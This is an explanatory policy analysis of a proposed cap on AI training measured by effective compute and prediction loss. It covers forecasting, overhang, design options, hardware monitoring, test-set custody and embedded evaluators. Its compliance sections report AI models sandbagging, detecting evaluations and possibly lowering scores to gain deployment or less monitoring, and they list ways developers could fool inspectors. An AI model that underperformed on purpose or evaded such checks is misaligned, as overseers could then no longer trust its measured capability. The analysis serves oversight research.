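Forecasting benchmark results took much more compute than forecasting loss, because one of the small models had to be larger. The target run took only about 20 times as much compute as the experiments behind the benchmark forecast. If the same ratios held for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP to forecast loss and 5 × 10²³ to forecast benchmark results.

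An error of one point would be acceptable for a cap if the benchmarks were far from saturation. But the result is for an average over 17 tasks, and the researchers found individual tasks hard to predict. They chose those 17 because at least one model with 154 million parameters did 10 points better than chance on each. If small models score at chance on a test, the developer has nothing to extrapolate from, and many of the capabilities that worry regulators are probably of this kind. The formula also worked only among models trained on the same data, so a developer would have to refit it for each new dataset.

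These forecasts don't cover post-training either. In the study of reinforcement learning curves described earlier, forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and they were less reliable for coding than for mathematics.

A benchmark-based cap would therefore need a wider margin. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, a finished model, extends 3.3 index points above the central value, which is equivalent to about twice the effective compute. Forecasting adds further error. A developer would probably have to plan for less than half the cap, compared with about 60% under a loss cap with forecasts accurate to within 1%.

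### Measuring the model during the run

A checkpoint's loss can be misleading because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, towards the end of a run. This makes the loss drop steeply, so a model could be well above the minimum loss at every checkpoint and still finish below it.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to allow for this drop. It divides each model's loss during training by its final loss and plots the result against the share of training completed. When the models had the same tokens per parameter and matching training settings, their curves nearly coincided, even though the largest run used about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

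The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the stretch from 25% to 50% of training with the curve of their smallest model. Suppose that halfway through training, the small models' loss was 8% above its final value, and the large model's loss is 0.920. Its predicted final loss is then 0.920 / 1.08, or 0.852. That is below the minimum of 0.856 and equivalent to about 1.26 times the cap, so the developer would have to shorten the run by about a fifth.

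The comparison can also show that something has gone wrong. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault caused a departure from the common curve well before the loss itself visibly rose, after 90% of training. An inspector who saw such a departure would have reason to ask whether the developer had a technical problem or had changed its method.

The inspector would have to measure loss on held-out text. In the models with the most training text per parameter, training loss fell faster than projected late in the run, but loss on held-out text stayed close to the projection.

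The developer would also have to train small comparison models with matching settings. Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, don't follow a common curve, because the number of tokens per parameter and other settings varied between sizes. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a comparison model a tenth of the size needs only about a hundredth of the compute. But the largest model Bergsma and colleagues trained this way had only 3.9 billion parameters, so the method would need testing at much larger sizes.

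A simpler check would be to copy the model at each checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate over a short extra run, and measure the result. This takes more compute, but it directly tests the model the developer would have if it finished training soon. It also stops a developer from keeping the learning rate high until the last official test.

### Measuring again after post-training

Pre-training ends when the model reaches the minimum loss allowed under the cap. Pre-training loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterward, as Kaplan also points out, so a second limit would have to cover those gains. Preferably, this would be a limit on a benchmark score measured with a fixed inference budget.

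The second limit could matter more than the first. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a model could most likely build smarter ones despite the limit on loss.

If a model exceeds the benchmark limit after post-training, the developer could go back to the last saved version that complied. The developer may post-train the same base model many times over the following years, so the inspector would have to test every substantial new version.

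### The budget from year to year

If a cap lets effective compute double each year and a developer's methods become three times as efficient each year, the developer's raw compute allowance shrinks by a third each year, to about 30% of the original after three years. The table shows how the raw allowance changes with other published rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Raw compute allowed after one year | After three years |
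|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 1.27x | 2.1x |
| 3x | 0.67x | 0.30x |
| 6x | 0.33x | 0.04x |
| 10x | 0.20x | 0.01x |

Effective compute after three years is 8x in every row. Under this cap, the regulator doesn't assume a rate of efficiency improvement, so faster or slower progress than expected changes only how much raw compute the developer may use. Under the scheduled discount described earlier, a wrong assumption about efficiency changes how capable the models may become.

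The developer could avoid the cuts by not using new methods. With its original recipe, it could double its raw compute each year and use 8x the starting amount after three years. But the new methods would give the same effective compute with only 0.30x, so the old recipe would take 27 times as much raw compute. Few developers would choose that unless they distrusted a new method or wanted to keep it secret.

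A cap on effective compute changes the incentive for efficiency research. Without a cap, a developer can use a more efficient method to train a better model for the same money, but a developer at the cap can only use it to train an equally good model for less. That is still valuable because it frees chips for serving customers or running more experiments. A developer far below the cap can still use more efficient methods to train better models and catch up with the leaders.

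A loss cap would also encourage developers to make their models smaller. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that training on 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 gives the same loss with 62% fewer parameters, but takes 67% more training compute. A developer at the loss limit has compute to spare, so it has reason to do this. The smaller model can generate about 2.6 times as many tokens on the same chips, so the developer could run more copies or let the model reason for longer. The benchmark limit would have to account for longer reasoning, but it wouldn't limit the number of copies.

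### Unused algorithmic progress

If developers keep finding better methods but the cap stops them from using those methods fully, unused progress accumulates. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as how much leading developers could quickly raise capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

Suppose the developer's stock of chips doubles each year while its efficiency triples. After three years, it could train a model with 216x the original effective compute, but the cap allows only 8x. The gap is 27x, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. If the regulator abolished the cap, the developer could make up nearly five years of permitted growth in one training run.

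This gap was Thomas Larsen's main reservation when he analysed OpenAI's proposal in November 2026. He points out that it doesn't matter much whether a developer holds back its new methods or uses them all in ever smaller runs, because either way it could train a much more capable model than it has. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that someone could leak or steal the unused methods, which would help other developers. A company that broke the cap, or was freed from it, could also quickly return close to the old trend.

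The gap depends on how much progress continues while training runs are kept small. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible with only eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. But some methods show their value only in large runs. Forethought points out that a developer must test such a method at many scales to learn how much it gains, which is harder while training runs stay small. If this slowed efficiency gains to a doubling each year, the gap after three years would be 8x instead of 27x. Larsen also expects weaker models to slow the discovery of new methods once AI does most of the research.

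The effect of ending the cap is also uncertain. AI Impacts asks whether a developer that had stopped making larger runs would then resume its old rate of growth or catch up to where it would have been. The delay would last if the developer only resumed its old rate, but catching up would erase most of it within a few training runs. A partial catch-up seems most likely, since the developer would have chips and methods ready but would never have tried those methods together at full scale.

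### Larsen's remedies

Larsen proposes limiting the build-up by moving compute away from research and by delaying internal deployment, so that a company has to wait before using a new model for its own work. He thinks both measures would also restrain post-training and make the cap harder to game.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a plan in which a company discloses what it uses its chips for, an independent auditor verifies this, and the company then reduces the share that goes to capabilities research. That share includes experiments, data generation, training, and the AI assistants that help with all three. In their illustration, it falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves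 AI, by a year. They published the plan quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

For internal deployment, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Larsen and Lifland both write for this group. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The group expects the delay to matter most if AI starts to improve itself quickly. The rule would also need data on how companies use their chips. Without that data, according to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), a company could break the rule on chips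 that nobody monitors.

In November Larsen wrote that these measures would prevent the build-up of unused algorithmic progress. The longer December analysis is more cautious. Both measures slow the discovery of new methods, but they leave other reserves that a company could use if the rules ended. It could move chips back from customer service, or start using a strong model it had held back. Larsen thinks the only way to avoid this entirely is to limit some resource more or less permanently, for example by destroying a large share of the world's AI chips. Larsen and colleagues also suggest limiting progress in pre-training algorithms directly, alongside training runs.

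Larsen still supports a loss cap without these additions, because it would slow AI development and unused progress is a net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the delay. The burst might also never come if the limits last or regulators lift them gradually. He and his colleagues nevertheless consider the cap weaker than some other proposals.

AI Futures Project itself argued earlier, in August, that extra time is worth most late in the process, when AI systems are more capable and can help with safety research. This weakens the case for a temporary cap, because a cap that holds for two years and then collapses would give developers more time now and possibly less later. The case for a loss cap is therefore much stronger if the rule includes a schedule for lifting it slowly.

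### Comparing the designs

A regulator could keep the limit fixed, raise it at a set rate each year, or lift it when developers reach a safety milestone, as Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It could also limit both effective and raw compute, so that a developer must stop at whichever limit it reaches first. The table compares these designs after three years, assuming that efficiency triples and the stock of chips doubles each year. The last column shows how much effective compute a developer could train with if the effective-compute limit suddenly ended, as a multiple of the allowed amount.

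| Design | Effective compute allowed | Raw compute used | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 1x | 0.04x | 216x |
| Doubling each year | 8x | 0.30x | 27x |
| Milestone not yet reached | 1x | 0.04x | 216x |
| Milestone just reached, next limit 4x higher | 4x | 0.15x | 54x |
| Doubling each year, with raw compute frozen | 8x | 0.30x | 3.4x |

A fixed cap is the easiest rule to state and check, because the minimum loss never changes. It also lets the most unused progress build up, so commercial pressure to end the cap would grow every year.

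A yearly growth rate relieves some of this pressure, and developers know roughly what they may train next. But the pace is the same whether models are harmless or close to a dangerous capability. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a slowdown should take developers slowly through the critical range of capabilities and change as evidence comes in. A regulator could do this by reviewing the growth rate each year.

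A milestone rule gives developers a strong reason to work on safety, since once they hit the limit, only progress on the milestone lets them train a more capable model. The same incentive could lead them to declare the milestone reached too early, so someone without a stake in the result should decide whether they have reached it. The rule should also set the next limit in advance. Otherwise, a developer that reaches the milestone after three years could move straight to 216x, with safety methods that may have been adequate only for slightly better models.

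The combined rule caps the developer's effective compute at the effective limit or at the raw limit times the developer's own efficiency multiplier, whichever is lower. The effective limit binds if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency improves only 1.57x a year, the frozen raw limit binds, and effective compute grows to 3.9x after three years instead of the 8x that the effective limit would allow.

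The raw limit also gives some protection if the measurement fails. If a developer makes its model look much weaker than it is, the developer still can't legally use more than its original amount of raw compute, so the most it could gain after three years is 27x instead of 216x. Inspectors can also check raw compute without testing the model. The combined rule therefore looks like the best of the four, although the raw limit would do little about post-training gains or research done with the spare chips.

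AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, estimated by outside assessors. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would reward a company for using safer but less efficient methods. But it depends on subjective estimates, and the group admits that such a limit would be more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments than a simpler rule.

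### Why the cap must cover unreleased models

A cap that applied only when a company released a model would miss much of what it is meant to limit, because a developer could train a model far above the cap and use it privately for research. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic already depends heavily on unreleased models. Kaplan's main concern, AI that improves itself without human oversight, would also probably arise first in private use.

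The developer could also use the unreleased model as a teacher. The developer could distil a smaller model from it, stop when the smaller model reached the limit, and release that model as compliant. It could repeat this each time the limit rose, with a teacher already trained. Anyone who stole the teacher would have its full capability immediately.

The limit should apply from the moment a model crosses it in training, whether or not the company plans to release or use the model. AI Futures Project similarly says that its simplest option, a temporary pause, would cover improvements to internal models, and that auditors would need to see evaluations of those models.

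Developers train thousands of small experimental models, and testing each one would be impractical, so a regulator could exempt runs too small to come near the limit. In the example, a run of 10²³ raw FLOP would need a multiplier of 1,000 to reach 10²⁶ effective FLOP, but the developer's best recipe has a multiplier of 10. The exemption would have to shrink as methods improve, and it shouldn't cover small models distilled from stronger ones.

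## Checking compliance and detecting manipulation

An inspector can estimate raw training compute without testing the model, from the number of chips, their running time and the speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 25% of peak, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. The share of peak speed is the hardest of these to observe from outside. If the inspector knows only that it was between 15% and 35%, the range Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, the total could be from 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's training logs would narrow this range.

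Effective compute depends on how well the model performs, so the inspector has to run the model or supervise someone who does.

| | Raw compute | Prediction loss | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Chip, power and training records | The base model's probability for each token of the test text | The post-trained model and its tools |
| What must stay secret | Nothing | The test text | The test questions |
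| What the parties must agree on | Which operations count | The mix of texts and their weights | The harness, the inference budget and how hard to try for a high score |
| Easiest way to cheat | Hide a run or split it up | Make the model predict the test text badly | Withhold the best version of the model |

The loss test takes little compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. It is harder to verify that the tested model is the one the developer trained. A developer could hand over an early checkpoint and keep the finished model, and an evaluator could not detect the swap from the loss score alone.

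### What hardware records can show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about their use or restrict them, and rates how ready each is. Several already work. Cloud companies record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work. Power meters can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training a language model or simulating the climate. Inspectors can visit data centres but can't be there all the time.

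More precise methods are further off. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already contain counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites one estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. The same review describes "proof of training" as being at a similarly early stage. In this scheme, the developer saves snapshots of the model and a record of the data order during training, and a verifier reruns parts of the training to see whether the results match. This would address the problem of the swapped model.

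The EU's compute rules currently depend on figures that developers report themselves, as did the rules the United States had until 2025. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies. According to one study cited in the review, a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an openly available model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. No cloud company would see the total unless the companies shared their records.

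These weaknesses matter less for a cap on a few large companies than for an international treaty. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid a rule from governments that can take chips apart in a laboratory. Companies would mostly rely on modified firmware or disguised workloads, which existing security techniques can address in principle. Against governments, the review recommends trying to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because no chip is completely tamper-proof.

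Even a perfect meter would count only operations, so it would miss most of the gains from better algorithms, distillation and fine-tuning that uses little compute. Ansari concludes that limits based only on training compute need constant adjustment and eventually capability tests as well. Hardware records are still useful under an effective-compute cap because they can show that a run took place, roughly how large it was, and whether the developer kept training after the official test.

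### How a measured score can be too low

Developers have usually had reasons to make their models look better than they are. They may tune a model to a popular benchmark, or report the best of several runs. A cap on effective compute reverses this incentive, because a weaker result allows a larger training run. Even small distortions would matter, since a 1% error in the loss changed effective compute by a factor of about 1.6 in the earlier example.

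A developer could lower a score without falsifying anything. If the test text is mostly code, the developer could leave most code out of pre-training, pass the test, and add the code later. This is manipulation only if the developer restores the model's programming ability after the test, because a model that never gets the code really is worse at programming. The developer could submit a model before its best post-training, or test it with poor instructions and few tools. All of these can also happen by accident, which would make intent hard to prove.

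The model could also deliberately do worse when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers two versions. People could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

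Evidence is growing that models recognise tests. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, noticed that some frontier models sometimes realised they were in an alignment test. A note of 16 November 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, covers 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and finds that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looks fake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

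A model that recognises a test may still fail it by mistake. An OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) found that six models followed warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in comparable real use. The models probably misunderstood the test, since they succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed what it measured, compared with 23% when they assumed the opposite goal. The tests and real cases were only approximately matched. However, a low score would affect a cap whether the model failed deliberately or by mistake.

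Most of this evidence concerns behaviour rather than capability, and it applies more to benchmarks than to prediction loss. In a loss test, a base model assigns a probability to each token of an ordinary document and cannot write out reasoning about whether it is being watched, so it seems less likely to underperform spontaneously. A developer could still train the model to predict certain text badly.

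Developers have a commercial reason to show strong results, because customers compare benchmark scores. A company that reported weak scores to the regulator while advertising strong ones would invite an investigation, so inspectors should always compare the two. But this pressure has little effect on models a company keeps for its own research, which it doesn't need to sell, or on the pre-training loss it reports, which customers don't see. A company could also pass the official test with a weak version, release a stronger one several months later, and attribute the difference to new post-training.

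### Who holds the test set

Under OpenAI's proposal, the published losses come from the company's internal code. Microsoft is the only other known user of that code, by special permission, so a cap needs a different test set that no developer controls.

The test text needs to be secret because a developer who knew it could lower the model's measured effective compute, either by removing similar material from the training data or by teaching the model to predict the text badly. Benchmark designers usually have the opposite worry, that a developer will train on the questions and raise the score. A developer under a cap has no reason to do this, because memorising the test text would make the model appear to have more effective compute than it does.

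An independent body could keep the test text secret and publish only its general composition, such as 30% code and 20% scientific papers. It could replace part of the text each year and keep the rest to check that scores remain comparable. Documents written after the model's training ended would be especially useful, since the developer could not have prepared for them. But the developer would know the broad subjects, so secrecy wouldn't stop it from neglecting an entire field.

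The test also requires the secret text and the developer's secret model to be on the same computer. The developer could copy the text if it runs the test, while the independent body would have to protect a very valuable model from theft. Secure areas on chips might eventually solve this, since they could prove that a particular test ran and gave a particular result without revealing the model. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that current versions did not yet support work spread over several graphics chips, which large models require. Until then, the simplest arrangement is probably for an inspector to bring the text to the developer's building, run the test on a machine disconnected from the network, and not use that text again for the same developer.

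### Using several measures

A regulator could measure loss on several kinds of text, add a capability index, and judge compliance by the highest reading. Suppose a model reads 0.6 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP on code, 1.4 × 10²⁶ on scientific papers and 0.9 × 10²⁶ on benchmarks. Under a cap of 10²⁶, it would be over the limit, although its average is just below. To hide the model's strength, a developer would have to lower every reading, which would be much harder without damaging the model.

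The highest of several noisy readings of effective compute is usually too high. If each reading is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the errors are independent, the highest of three will be about 1.4 times the true value on average, and the highest of ten about 1.9 times. An honest developer would therefore have to leave a margin below the cap. The regulator could compensate by raising the cap or using the second-highest reading, though using the second-highest would let a developer keep one exceptional ability.

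Capping the highest reading is also strict on specialised models. Magic's efficiency relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro varied sixfold between types of text, and the cap would apply to the type on which a company's model does best. This strictness is useful when a model is unusually good at AI research.

### Testing what fine-tuning can bring out

An inspector who suspects that a model is scoring below its true ability could fine-tune it. If a short period of training on correct answers raises the score sharply, the model probably had much of the ability already. The inspector could give the same training to an earlier model of known ability to check whether the improvement is unusually large.

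At 1% of the pre-training compute, fine-tuning the model in the opening example would take 10²³ FLOP, or about seven hours on the developer's cluster. That is feasible for a few models a year. But reinforcement learning at some developers now takes about as much compute as pre-training, and an inspector can't repeat months of work by a specialised team. The inspector's result would therefore be a lower bound on what the model could do. The test would detect crude suppression and poor prompting, but could underestimate a model that will later get better post-training.

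Fine-tuning is the best check on a model that recognises tests, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. Making tests more realistic becomes less effective over time. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Raw compute as a cross-check

A second limit, on raw compute, bounds how much a developer can gain by deceiving the inspector. Measuring raw compute also helps the inspector detect deception. Suppose last year's model had an efficiency multiplier of 10, and chip records indicate that this year's model used 10²⁵ FLOP. If the official test gives an effective compute of only 3 × 10²⁵, the implied multiplier has fallen to 3. Methods rarely get that much worse in a year, so the inspector should investigate the drop.

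A drop in the multiplier could have an innocent explanation, such as the developer overtraining a small, cheap model or choosing data for a narrow purpose. A developer could also avoid any drop by understating every model's effective compute by the same factor from the beginning. Its multiplier might then look low compared with other developers', but efficiency varies widely between companies, so that wouldn't prove manipulation. A cross-check with raw compute is therefore good at detecting sudden manipulation but poor at detecting consistent understatement.

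### Embedded evaluators

People inside a company may learn of manipulation that no test would show. Lowering a model's score usually involves several employees, who choose data, schedule training and discuss the results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access".

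Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to that of its own staff, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. They have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was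 justified. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, for example, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, the records an inspector would need to look for manipulation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can publish findings from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so.

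Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

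The restrictions on conversation matter for a cap because an assessor with access to the model can measure its loss alone, but would learn of a decision to hold back a dataset until after the test mainly from the people who made that decision. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better suited to uncovering such decisions than OpenAI's. Neither company has asked evaluators to enforce a limit on effective compute, and both programmes are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies that grant them access. Under a binding cap, the regulator would have to choose the evaluators, pay them, and guarantee their access even after an unfavourable report.

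### Trade secrets

Properly checking compliance with a cap would give outsiders access to some of a developer's most valuable information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report illustrate the drawback of withholding information. Because of them, METR wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

The redactions limited what METR could publish but not what it could examine. METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented. It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A regulator with similar access could enforce a cap without publishing the training recipe or anything else beyond whether each model complied. To enforce a limit on loss, it wouldn't even need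 to know the architecture.

Competitors are harder to satisfy, because a developer that stops at the limit needs to believe that the others have stopped too, and a one-word verdict from an inspector it doesn't trust won't be enough. Publishing each model's loss on a common test would help and reveals fairly little by itself, but publishing raw compute as well would expose each developer's efficiency. The regulator could instead keep the raw compute figures confidential and let inspectors approved by several developers examine them.

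Anthropic's safety argument for its redactions is that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing methods but a poor one against showing them to a regulator. The company also benefits commercially from the secrecy, so somebody else should decide which details are dangerous to publish.

### Developers outside the monitored group

All these checks require the inspector to be able to find the developer. A small group that trains a model on its own chips will not submit it for testing, so nobody can measure the model's effective compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers efficiency gains one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development.

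Barnett starts from a proposed international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters into monitored data centres, leaving small clusters unmonitored. Efficiency gains weaken this arrangement. Dangerous models eventually fall below the threshold in monitored data centres, so governments have to lower it. Later, the same models need little enough compute to be trained on unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train them, controlling compute would probably become impossible.

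How soon an unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model depends on how quickly the compute needed falls. Suppose the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the cluster has 16 chips like those in the opening example. At 25% of peak speed, the cluster can perform about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall by a factor of about 800 for it to train the model in that time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 1.9x in the table is Forethought's estimate for progress at a constant, very small amount of compute.

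| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.9x | about 10 |
| 3x | about 6 |
| 10x | about 3 |
| 60x | under 2 |

The 60x figure is a catch-up rate, so it is plausible for outsiders only if they can obtain stronger models or their outputs. The slower rates may also be more realistic for small clusters, where scale-dependent methods help less. However, outsiders could combine several permitted clusters over the internet. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, though it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the frontier.

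Outsiders may not need to train a model if they can copy one. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on only a few, according to Barnett, and the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which is easy to copy. A developer that exceeds the cap can return to an earlier checkpoint, but an inspector can't be sure the stronger model is gone, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Developers therefore have a good reason to stop training well before the limit.

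Barnett recommends tracking AI chips, discouraging direct sales to small buyers in favour of cloud access, and possibly placing permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. He thinks governments would also need to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could monitor such research partly by interviewing researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and the approach would largely fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

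Restricting research would be a much larger intervention than capping a few companies, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That uncertainty is his reason for acting early, but it also makes it hard to say how much restriction would be justified now. The problem he describes still applies to an effective-compute cap, because unmonitored developers would need less compute if a capped developer's unused methods leaked.
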